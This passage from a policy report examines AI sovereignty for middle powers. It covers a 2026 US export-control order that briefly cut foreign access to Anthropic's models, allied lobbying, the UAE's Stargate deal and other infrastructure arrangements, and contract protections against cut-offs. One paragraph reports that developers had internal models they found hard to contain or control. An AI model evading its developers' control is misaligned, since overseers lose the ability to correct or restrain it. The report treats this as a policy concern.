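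Lutnick relied on two powers. One, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers goods that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Foreign persons included companies incorporated abroad and anyone in the United States who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident, including some of Anthropic's staff. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

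Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. It did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Reddie suggests that the total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout, which limited the damage for customers who could switch to them.

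Many lawyers doubted that Lutnick had the power to do this. Someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model's technology. BIS itself had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to Lutnick's position, because export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answers might count if they helped someone build a cyberweapon.

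On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside. Commerce withdrew the order a week later. Legal doubts about such orders give little protection to a government that depends on a foreign model, because a developer facing criminal penalties will comply with an order before challenging it.

On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order, letting certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. Quartz (2026) put the number of partners at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Fable remained unavailable. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models.

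Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government expanded early access to new models that advanced capabilities relevant to national security, and a significant share of compute for testing and research. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the two weeks were spent ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The order had stopped Anthropic from selling its best product, and Anthropic made substantial concessions to the government before it could sell it again.

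BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law did not require a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

### A model that foreigners never received

While Fable was still off, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. Two White House offices asked it to stagger the launch, and on 26 June the company offered the model to about 20 partners. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, it called the limits a short-term step toward general release within weeks, and objected to making them permanent because that would keep the best tools from users, including "global partners".

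The delay in access to GPT-5.6 may be the more useful precedent for a government that wants to ration AI. Washington didn't need a letter or a contested reading of export law, and no one lost access they already had. Businesses noticed at once when Fable stopped working, but a Ruritanian bank that has never used GPT-5.6 can't show how the delay harmed it. Its government would struggle even to establish that Washington had turned the bank down.

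### What the allies asked for and got

G7 leaders met at Evian, in France, from 15 to 17 June, while the models were still switched off. Emmanuel Macron said he had forcefully urged Trump not to keep the best AI for the United States alone, and warned that American AI firms could lose value if their government turned access on and off, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). He also warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, called for "broad and inclusive" access. Washington refused Britain's request for an exemption, DW reported, although a British government institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

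Several G7 members raised the idea of a "trusted partners" scheme with Lutnick at the start of the summit. It would let allied countries or companies use the most advanced American models, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models*. On the last day, Macron told Reuters that he expected progress in the coming weeks (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

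Nine days later Washington named trusted partners, and Anthropic said the ones it could serve were American organisations. At the end of June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore its international partners' access to Mythos 5. In September Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described the successor, Mythos 5.1, as limited to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Allies regained access to Fable on the same day as everyone else, so their lobbying does not seem to have won them better terms.

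Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. The evidence supports him on the motive. The order treated a British hospital and a Chinese laboratory alike, and Washington asked allied governments for nothing in exchange for lifting it, so there was no linkage by the tests in the previous section.

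Users lost access even though the cut-off was unintended, and a domestic quarrel may have contributed to it. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company wanted to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the June order as further punishment, while others thought the company had invited it by repeatedly describing its product as dangerous. If the quarrel did play a part, Ruritania could have lost access however good an ally it was, and no concession by its government would have prevented that.

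### The rules in December 2026

The United States now has no standing licence requirement for access to models. On 19 November a new BIS rule formally repealed the Diffusion Framework and deleted its unused control on weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. But the 2018 act on which Lutnick relied is still in force, so Commerce could send another letter at any time. An executive order of 2 June also directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme giving them up to 30 days with a new model before its wider release. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) complained in July that the country still had no standard process for judging a model's risks, so officials used blunt tools whenever a worry came up.

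The November rule is stricter on chips. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip speed. An Nvidia H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 of them. That is around 1% of what Ruritania would have if the world's compute outside the two leaders were distributed in proportion to GDP.

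Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) thinks the chips are too likely to end up in China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report what they do. A Brazilian firm that wants to build a data centre in São Paulo must therefore wait for Washington's permission, but Amazon need not. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds that countries that tolerate evasion may face consequences including import restrictions. That is closer to linkage than anything in the June order, since a country that fails to police its data centres could lose sales of unrelated goods in the American market.

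China has similar powers. Compliance Week notes that Beijing has had rules on releasing models since 2023 and would need to add little to them. Woodward and Rogoyski think Beijing might restrict future open-weight models if, for example, someone used one to attack Chinese interests. Users would then be left with the versions already released, which would fall further behind each year.

### Losing access without an order

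A country can also lose access because it can't pay. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the current model at $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million received. A token is a piece of text a little shorter than a word. If each of Ruritania's 400,000 civil servants sent 200,000 tokens and received 20,000 on each of 220 working days, the bill would be about $211 million a year, or 0.014% of GDP. If AI agents working in the background used twenty times as much, it would reach $4.2 billion, close to 0.3% of GDP. Ruritania could afford that, but a country with a tenth of its income per head would struggle.

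The price trend has been favourable so far, since Fable 5.1 cost $10 and $50. That counts somewhat against Leicht's argument that a shortage of compute will make developers choosy about their customers. But developers can ration without raising prices. When Fable returned in July, most subscribers could spend only half their weekly allowance on it for the first week and then had to buy credits. OpenAI offered its fastest version of GPT-5.6 only to selected customers while it expanded capacity. Neither company favoured Americans, as far as their announcements show. If supply became much tighter, the order in which customers got served would matter a great deal, and American officials would want a say in it.

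A developer may also decide not to sell its best model. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

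A decision to withhold a model from public release would shut out an American bank as much as a Ruritanian one. The US government would have an advantage over Ruritania's, though, because Anthropic has promised it early access to models that matter for national security. Ruritania might not know what it was missing, so any estimate of its gap to the frontier based on public models would be too low. It might also be better off without a model that its own makers could not control, and the American public has much the same interest.

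Finally, a supplier can get into financial trouble. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the leading developers as commercially fragile because their borrowing far exceeds their earnings. They expect that a buyer would take over a failing developer, perhaps changing its prices and slowing development.

### How much the June precedent proves

The United States imposed the order in an evening, on doubtful legal authority and without consulting allies, and a powerful company obeyed. Neither commercial contracts nor friendship with the United States ruled this out. Most customers had no remedy under their contracts, because the law had required the supplier to comply.

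The cut-off also lasted only 18 days. This lowers the estimate in the previous section, because the losses end when the supplier restores access, even if Ruritania has not yet found a replacement. On the same assumptions, 18 days without the model would cost about $370 million, and the threat could extract a policy worth $74 million instead of $750 million. Even these figures are too high for the June cut-off, because customers could fall back on Opus 4.8.

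Washington had strong reasons to relent quickly. Anthropic had just filed confidentially for a stock market listing, and Rozenshtein thought the government also wanted a settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. American developers need their foreign revenue to pay for chips and data centres. More than 170 technology executives argued in an open letter that the curbs deprived cybersecurity defenders of their strongest tools.

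But many of the people who wanted Fable back were Americans, who had lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them from foreigners. Companies now have a reason to learn to do so. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to map which of their users were foreign nationals and which of their systems used the restricted models. If developers can separate users by nationality next time, a ban could leave American customers untouched, and there would be much less pressure at home to end it. An order aimed at Ruritania alone would be easier still to sustain, because companies can identify a government customer without checking individual users' nationality. Sanctions aimed at one country can last for years, as when Iranian banks were cut off from SWIFT in 2012 and stayed off for nearly four years.

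The models were also only three days old. Some firms had already built them into their work, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses that stopped mid-task, but no government had spent years reorganising a tax office around Fable 5. The June cut-off is therefore little guide to how much harm a country would suffer if it had. It is better evidence of how quickly access can end.

### An email account and a satellite signal

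The best-known recent example of an American measure taken in response to a foreign body's policy involves email. In February 2025 Trump authorised sanctions against the International Criminal Court over its arrest warrants for Israeli leaders, and the Treasury then sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

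Microsoft disputed the story that spread from there, saying it had never stopped serving the court and had been in contact with it throughout the process that ended with the sanctioned official being disconnected. It remains unclear who closed the account. Either way, an official of a court that the United States has never joined lost a basic working tool because his supplier was subject to American law. The sanctions were over the court's warrants, which had nothing to do with email, so this case meets the linkage test, unlike the Fable order. But it did not work as coercion. The court kept its warrants, and later in 2025 it decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

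Sanctions of this kind could reach AI accounts as easily. The United States could cut off one judge or one regulator in Ruritania while leaving its hospitals and ministries connected. That would cause far less outcry abroad than cutting off the whole country, but other officials would still notice.

Fear of a cut-off can lead even close allies to build their own systems before any cut-off has happened, as it did with satellite navigation. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and after that it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. European governments had been US allies for half a century, but they approved their own system, Galileo, in 2002, and it began initial services in December 2016. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no assurance from a state that controls a technology is fully credible. They think the problem is worse in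 AI because private firms hold the technology and owe duties to their shareholders as well as to their home government.

Galileo, Europe's alternative to GPS, is an imperfect precedent for AI for two reasons. First, GPS satellites broadcast to anyone with a receiver, so an extra user costs the United States nothing and Washington can't easily cut off a single ministry. An AI developer can easily cut off a single customer, and saves compute when it does. Second, a navigation signal that is good enough to land aircraft this year will still be good enough in ten years, whereas a model that matches the frontier when it is finished may be well behind within a year. Europe took more than fourteen years to build Galileo but could then maintain it at a fairly steady cost. A country that wanted the same insurance against losing frontier models would have to keep paying to develop new ones.

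## What an AI infrastructure deal gives a country and what it takes

Few governments can respond to the risk of a cut-off by building a whole system themselves, as Europe did with Galileo. Most buy one from a foreign company or let the company build it on their territory, and both sides call the result sovereign. Such a deal can give a country computing power years earlier than it could have managed alone. The independence it gains depends on what would still work if the foreign companies left, which differs between layers of the AI stack.

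### Who can stop each layer

The table below assumes a middle power that buys from American suppliers. With Chinese suppliers, Chinese law would replace American law in most rows.

| Layer | Who can stop it | Under whose law | How fast | What the country could do instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The US Commerce Department, by refusing a licence; the chipmaker, by selling elsewhere | American, even for chips made in Taiwan | New deliveries stop at once, but installed chips run for years | Buy ahead, hold spares, test a second make of chip |
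| Data centre | The host government, the owner, the power company, an enemy with missiles | The host country's | Hours after an attack or power failure, otherwise months | Use a second site and keep a copy of essential data abroad |
| Cloud operator | The operator or its home government | The operator's home country as well as the host's | Hours to days | Put a local company in charge, with staff who can run the system alone |
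| Model | The developer or its home government | The developer's home country | Minutes to hours on the developer's servers; an installed copy may keep working | Sign up a second developer and keep an open-weight model installed |
| Updates | The suppliers of software and models | The suppliers' home countries | Nothing breaks on the first day, but security and quality decline over months | Keep a tested copy of everything and employ security engineers |
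| Finance | Investors, lenders, the main tenant | Whichever law the contract names | Usually between building phases | Pay by milestone and keep a right to take over an unfinished site |

Suppose Ruritania persuades an American company to build a data centre outside its capital. American staff run the cloud, and the tax office uses a closed American model on it. After an order like the one in June 2026, Ruritania would still have the building, the power line and the chips, but its officials might not have the passwords. The tax office would stop work even though every machine it used was in Ruritania. If a Ruritanian company ran the same building and had an open-weight model ready on the same chips, the tax office could carry on, perhaps with worse answers. Keeping the service running therefore depends less on where the chips are than on who holds the administrator accounts and whether a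 usable model is already on the machines.

Possession helps most with chips. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch, so a country that already has them can keep using them. Updates are the easiest layer to overlook. A cloud platform needs constant security fixes, and once its makers publish a fix, attackers know which flaw to look for in systems that haven't received it.

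### What the companies sell

*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) reviews the sovereign AI products of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI. It draws on public announcements and counts a project only if the seller presented it in terms of sovereignty. An Nvidia project, for example, had to be called an "AI factory". The figures therefore depend on how companies market their projects as much as on what they build. As of June 2026, the paper counts Nvidia AI factories in 25 countries and 18 partnerships under the OpenAI for Countries programme. About half of those partnerships are tied to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture, and six concern only education.

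The four Stanford HAI researchers think the companies' products usually rearrange a country's dependence on American firms and sometimes deepen it. This conclusion is somewhat more believable because it is unflattering to the companies, even though Stanford HAI has taken money from four of the five and one of the researchers is a consultant to Google.

Nvidia comes closest to selling countries ownership of their AI infrastructure. Its AI factory is a ready-made computing centre, often run by a national telecoms company, that in some cases takes as little as 90 days to deploy. But a country that later wants to use AMD or Intel chips has to rewrite a lot of code. Nvidia earns roughly $30 billion a year from sovereign AI, 14% of its revenue. OpenAI sells access to ChatGPT. A partner country can adapt it to its language and store data at home, but cannot inspect or modify the underlying model.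 Meinhardt and colleagues say the sellers also bring real benefits, including a first chance at advanced chips for local developers who used to be at the back of the queue.

The cloud companies sell three arrangements, which protect against different things.

In the most common arrangement, the American company owns and runs the cloud and adds controls over where data goes and who can read it. Microsoft lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud, so a foreign court that obtained the stored data couldn't read it. This protects secrets but doesn't keep the service running. Microsoft and AWS have also promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues take the promise as an admission that the controls leave American jurisdiction in place. In June, Anthropic switched its models off within hours, while a customer took eleven days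 to sue.

France has tried putting French companies in charge of American software. S3NS, majority-owned by the defence group Thales, runs a cloud on Google's technology, and Bleu, a venture of Orange and Capgemini, does the same with Microsoft's. French staff control the systems, so an American order would not immediately shut them down, but the updates still come from Google and Microsoft. AWS's European Sovereign Cloud gives less legal protection because AWS owns it through German subsidiaries, although its staff live in the EU and its equipment is separate from the rest of AWS.

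The strongest protection against a cut-off is a disconnected cloud, which runs inside the customer's building with no link to the supplier's network. Armed forces and intelligence agencies are the main buyers. Few details are public, and Meinhardt and colleagues note doubts about how isolated some of these systems are. A disconnected cloud also gets fixes and new models late, because someone has to carry them in.

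### What governments build

The Center for a New American Security's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) covers the same market from the buyers' side. To qualify, a project must have documented government support (such as money, land or tax credits), serve a stated national interest, and deliver actual chips, models or data. Infrastructure must be located in the country or its region. The minimum public contribution is only $2 million for infrastructure and $250,000 for models and data, so that poorer countries are not left out. The index excludes the United States and China, as well as contracts that merely buy ready-made access to a foreign model. A government that gave ChatGPT to every official and built nothing would not appear, so the index is a poor guide to which countries are most dependent.

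*Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) reports that the first version of a count of sovereign AI projects, which Chavez compiled with two other people, had 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions in April 2026. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), using data to June, raised the count to 184 projects in 67 countries. Forty per cent of those countries had only one project. Infrastructure made up 80% of the projects launched in the first half of the year.

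CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* found that more than three-fifths of sovereign AI infrastructure and model projects disclosed a foreign partner. Four-fifths of those involved an American one, so American companies were in about half of all projects. Nvidia supplied the chips for 45% of infrastructure projects. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between the two versions of the index, though some of that rise may reflect less disclosure rather than more independence. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any sovereign computing project outside China that uses no American technology.

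The spending figures need more caution. The Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed, but CNAS had to add together vague plans, signed contracts and money already spent, because the sources often don't distinguish them. A budget can also be a poor guide to computing power. Abu Dhabi's sovereign AI cloud, which is already operating, has a listed budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That comes to almost $900,000 a chip, so most of the money must pay for something else. Oracle, an American company, runs the cloud for the emirate's government, and the data stays in the emirate.

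### The Emirati deal, clause by clause

In May 2025 Donald Trump and Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, the president of the United Arab Emirates, announced a plan for the largest AI campus outside the United States. No other middle power has made as large an AI deal with Washington, and enough time has passed to compare its terms with the results.

The United Arab Emirates would host five gigawatts of data centres on ten square miles of Abu Dhabi. G42 would build the campus and American companies would help operate it. G42 is an AI firm controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the national security adviser and the president's brother. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, one-gigawatt cluster whose partners include OpenAI and Oracle. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*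 (Zanon, 2026).

The Emirates give up the most control in the clause about customers. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) reserves the campus's computing power for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. The two governments also agreed to check together who the customers are. The Emirates supply the land and the electricity but cannot decide alone who uses the machines. An Emirati ministry that wants to use the campus would normally be the customer of an American company.

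The campus also needs chips, and every shipment needs an American licence. A preliminary deal allowed the Emirates to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027, according to TechInformed. About a fifth would go to G42 and much of the rest to American operators there, PC Gamer reported. The first licences, in autumn 2025, went only to American companies such as Oracle, and NDTV carried a report that G42 got none. Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) put Microsoft's allowance at more than 60,000 chips, though Microsoft's figure was in equivalents of an older, slower model. In November, the U.S. Department of Commerce allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 top Blackwell chips, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. That was about a third of the yearly share that the preliminary deal implied for G42.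 Humain, a Saudi company, got the same allowance.

The US government attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to those approvals, and the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, has urged the government to publish them. While the conditions are secret, outsiders can't tell whether they only stop chips from reaching China or also restrict what G42 may do with its own computers.

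In exchange, the Emirates agreed to cut their AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centres, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). According to Fortune (2025), the first demand reflected concerns that China might obtain the chips or rent time on them, and about G42's links to Huawei. G42 had already partly met that demand by agreeing to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

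The investment clause has less to do with security. The Decoder's *USA approves billion-dollar Nvidia AI chip exports* says the deal ties chip shipments to matching Emirati investment in the United States. American officials put the planned total at $1.4 trillion over ten years, which is probably an aspiration, since it would take about a quarter of the Emirates' GDP every year. But the first licences came only after the Emirates had made concrete plans to invest, according to the report NDTV carried. This is linkage by the tests used earlier, because access to chips depended on something unrelated to keeping them safe. Since chips arrive in batches, Washington can ask the Emirates for more before each one.

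By December 2026 the campus had its first two buildings. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that they will provide 200 megawatts, a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4% of the five gigawatts. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that the site is entering commissioning, the testing that comes before normal use. At roughly two kilowatts a chip, including cooling, 200 megawatts could run about 100,000 Blackwells, nearly three times G42's allowance. Most of the chips needed to fill both buildings would therefore have to come in under someone else's licence.

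### The Iranian strikes

In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March these attacks damaged two AWS data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. The Straits Times reported that the company's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video that included a map of its supposed location. The site, whose location had not been public, is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed.

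Six people told Reuters that the Emirates were revising the plan and would probably spread most of the later phases around the country instead of building them on one campus. They were considering interceptors against drones and missiles, underground halls, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data. The first phase would go ahead with extra protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the project's details.

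No export control or contract could have prevented this damage. The Emirates had accepted American data centres partly to secure their supply of AI, and that American presence helped make the country a target. The strikes also show a weakness in rules that require all government data to stay in the country, which leave a government nowhere else to run its services if its data centres are destroyed. Estonia has long kept a copy of its essential records in a "data embassy", a data centre in Luxembourg where Estonian law applies. For a country within missile range of an enemy, a foreign site like that may do more to keep services running than another domestic one.

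### Partner or vassal

Chatham House judged the Emirates a partner rather than a vassal because they brought capital, energy and a useful location. Its paper came out in February 2026 and was updated in mid-March, which left little time to take the strikes into account. The paper also lists the costs of alignment. A junior partner has few options if the superpower's priorities shift, may have to adopt standards it dislikes, and loses access to the rival superpower's technology.

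Sceptics cite the same deal. The Emirates made their concessions first, giving up Chinese partners and planning investments, and Washington decides how many chips they get in return. Leicht thinks the Emirates were in no position to demand much. Meinhardt and colleagues worry more generally that OpenAI's programme, which is coordinated with the US government, could bind a partner country strategically to American interests, with no way out if OpenAI became its only route to the best models.

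The Emirates would find it hard to stop relying on American chips but easier to stop relying on American models, since nothing stops them from running open-weight models on the chips they own. They also have more means to retaliate than most countries, because they can slow their investments and American companies have expensive equipment in Abu Dhabi. But the money they have already put into American data centres is under American law, which weakens the threat. Washington plainly has a say in Emirati AI policy, but there is much less evidence that its influence has spread to other important policies. China is still the Emirates' largest trading partner outside oil, and in 2024 they joined BRICS, which includes China and Russia. They are therefore dependent in one field, as Finland was in foreign policy, and Chatham House's description fits them better than "vassal" does. That description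 would stop fitting if Washington used a chip licence to demand, say, an end to Chinese investment in Emirati ports.

### Britain, Malaysia and Kazakhstan

Britain had less trouble with chip licences than the Emirates but still lost its project. In September 2025, during Trump's state visit, the two governments signed a Tech Prosperity Deal and OpenAI announced Stargate UK. In December Washington suspended work on the government deal. Newspapers attributed this to American frustration over British food standards and Britain's tax on digital companies, neither of them related to AI. OpenAI then separately shelved Stargate UK. It also stepped back from big projects in Norway and the United States, so saving money is a likelier motive than putting pressure on Britain. Meinhardt and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have wanted to look disciplined before selling shares to the public. A clause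 allowing the government to take over the site would have helped with the data centre's financial failure, but not with Washington linking the technology deal to other disputes.

The Chinese offer has run into different trouble. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would install 3,000 servers with Huawei's Ascend AI chips. A week earlier the US Commerce Department had warned that using Ascend chips anywhere might break American export rules. Within a day or so Teo's office withdrew the remarks, and the trade ministry said the project was a private venture without government backing. Malaysia seems to have backed down in anticipation of American pressure, but nobody has shown that the government wanted the servers or that no American official called.

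Kazakhstan relies on both American and Chinese suppliers for AI. American export controls delayed the Nvidia chips for its first supercomputer, Meinhardt and colleagues report. The Chinese company 01.AI gave direct technical support for Kazakhstan's national language model, AlemLLM, and, according to CNAS, reportedly provided a proprietary Chinese model as the starting point. Kazakhstan therefore needs Washington's permission to get hardware and a Chinese company's cooperation to improve the model. Either supplier could delay the next version of the system, though neither could easily shut the whole system down.

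### Two blocs?

The United States and China now both have programmes for selling AI abroad. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program, which supports companies that sell American AI as a full package, from chips to applications. Companies could apply from April 2026. Consortia of American companies compete for federal help, and in return Washington hopes to shape the standards and governance that other countries adopt, according to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026).

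A package is quick for the buyer, and federal loans or guarantees could lower the risk that finance dries up, as it did in Britain. But it also puts every layer under one country's law, so one political quarrel could affect them all. CNAS (2026) observed in February that many countries are hedging in case Washington changes the rules or uses their dependence as leverage. Buying everything from America under an export programme would increase the dependence that worries them.

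The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate friendly countries on the supply chain behind the stack, from minerals and chipmaking to energy and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration, and Qatar, the Emirates and India joined in early 2026. The declaration is not a treaty, and it does not stop members buying from China. Several members make things that American AI companies need, which makes them more useful to Washington than typical customers.

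China has proposed its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang presented it in Shanghai in July 2025 as open to all countries, with help for poorer ones. Chinese companies offer free model weights, and Huawei runs data centres for cloud customers in countries such as Egypt and Saudi Arabia. But these companies have few chips to sell. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei was offering potential customers in the Gulf and Thailand only small batches of its Ascend AI chips.

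Most evidence so far suggests that countries taking American chips are not giving up Chinese models, as they would be if the exclusivity terms were dividing the world into two blocs. CNAS counts national projects built on Alibaba's Qwen models in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the Emirates. Two of these countries signed the Pax Silica declaration, and one of them, the Emirates, had promised in May 2025 to cut its AI ties with China. Four months after that promise, G42 and Abu Dhabi's AI university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Qwen. American models still make up three-fifths of the foreign base models that CNAS could identify, but Chinese ones barely appeared before 2025.

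The chip market is closer to a single American sphere of influence, because Washington can punish the use of Huawei's chips and Huawei can't supply enough of them anyway. This resembles one of Lake's economic zones, except that only one power can enforce it. Countries can keep some independence by running Chinese open-weight models on American chips. Washington could end that option by banning Chinese models in its chip licences, which would be a much stronger sign of blocs than any summit declaration. China could have a similar effect by no longer publishing its models' weights.

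### What to put in the contract

A government that accepts a deal can still negotiate over what happens if it goes wrong. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht separates three risks that buyers tend to treat as one: the supplier may overcharge, ration supply or cut the customer off. He argues that each needs its own remedy. A country that only fears higher prices doesn't need its own models, and a pricing clause won't help a country that is cut off. He mostly describes policies, which the contract terms below attempt to turn into clauses.

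Leicht relies on competition to protect against overcharging. A data-centre contract should let the host country run any developer's models on the machines, and the government should own the software that connects the model to its records, so that it can switch models. Ruritania could also write a ceiling on price rises into the contract, but this matters less than being able to switch suppliers, because a supplier can keep the price fixed and quietly serve a weaker model.

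Rationing is harder to prevent, because a government can't stockpile AI as it can oil, and suppliers can invent a shortage that no contract covers. A contract can reserve capacity and penalize the supplier for not delivering it, but the penalty has to be large. Suppose Ruritania pays the $211 million a year estimated earlier for its civil service, and other customers would pay twice that for the same compute. Even after refunding Ruritania's fee, the supplier would gain $211 million by diverting all the compute, so the penalty on top of the refund has to exceed that amount. Leicht also advises buying from several suppliers in different places, for example in the Gulf, in Norway and at home, so that one shortage doesn't affect everything.

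No contract can fully protect against a cut-off, since a government order overrides it, as Anthropic's customers found in June. But Ruritania can get the important things delivered beforehand. For defence and other critical work, Leicht suggests secure domestic data centres and suitable contracts with developers. The most valuable term would put a copy of the model on those machines, with a right to keep running it if the service stops. Developers guard their weights closely and Washington might refuse a licence, so few countries will get this. Leicht also suggests that allies keep a weaker developer such as Mistral going as a shared fallback. Chatham House adds that agreements should state when either side may suspend them, and that governments should set aside money and negotiate with alternative suppliers in advance.

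A standby system costs money whether or not anyone uses it. On the assumptions used earlier, a long cut-off would let the supplier force Ruritania into a policy concession worth up to $750 million. If a standby system could do half the work, the limit would fall to $375 million. A government that expected one such threat every five years would save up to $75 million a year on average, so a system that cost $200 million a year would not pay for itself on these grounds. It might still be worth having for the army, or for a cut-off that comes without a demand, like the one in June, which Ruritania could not have avoided by conceding.

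## How much a country needs the best models

How good a fallback model has to be depends on the work it takes over. Much government work, such as translating benefits forms, matching payments to taxpayers' records or summarising planning applications, needs only a fixed level of ability. Once a model can do one of these jobs reliably, a more capable model adds little. For these threshold uses, a country that relies on weaker models starts some months later than others but loses almost nothing after that.

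In a contest such as cyber defence, a country's success depends on how its model compares with its rival's. A model that finds a flaw in ten hours protects a network well if the attacker's model needs twenty hours, and badly if it needs five. Some military work and some trade are also contests, as are research races in which the first to file a patent takes most of the reward. A country that lags in a contest does not catch up just by waiting for better models, because its rival's models keep improving too.

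Most organisations do both competitive and non-competitive work. In an army, for example, planners compete with their counterparts in other armies, while the clerks who order boots and translate manuals do not.

How much a country needs the best models therefore depends on five things:

- Its mix of uses. A country with a large software industry and a hostile neighbour is in more contests than one whose firms mostly serve local customers.
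- The lag of the alternatives, meaning how long the models it could fall back on take to match the best ones.
- The speed of progress. If ability doubled every two years, a model three months behind would have 92% of the ability of the best one. If it doubled every 3.6 months, the same model would have 56%.
- What its adversaries can run, since they may not have the best models either.
- How well its institutions can use AI at all. A ministry that keeps its records on paper gains little from any model.

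### Speed and the frontier premium

No middle power can do much about how fast AI advances or how far the alternatives lag behind the best models. These two factors roughly match the variables, speed and the frontier premium, in the October 2026 matrix by Winter-Levy and his co-authors. The names of the three scenarios other than Chokepoint World indicate the remaining combinations of speed and premium, and the two variables suggest what a country should do in each.

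| Scenario | Progress | Gap | What pays off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Using cheap models widely and well; access deals matter little |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Reorganising firms and ministries quickly, since everyone has good models |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Negotiating a good tier, and perhaps building with allies |
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Holding something the leader needs, so that it is reluctant to cut the country off |

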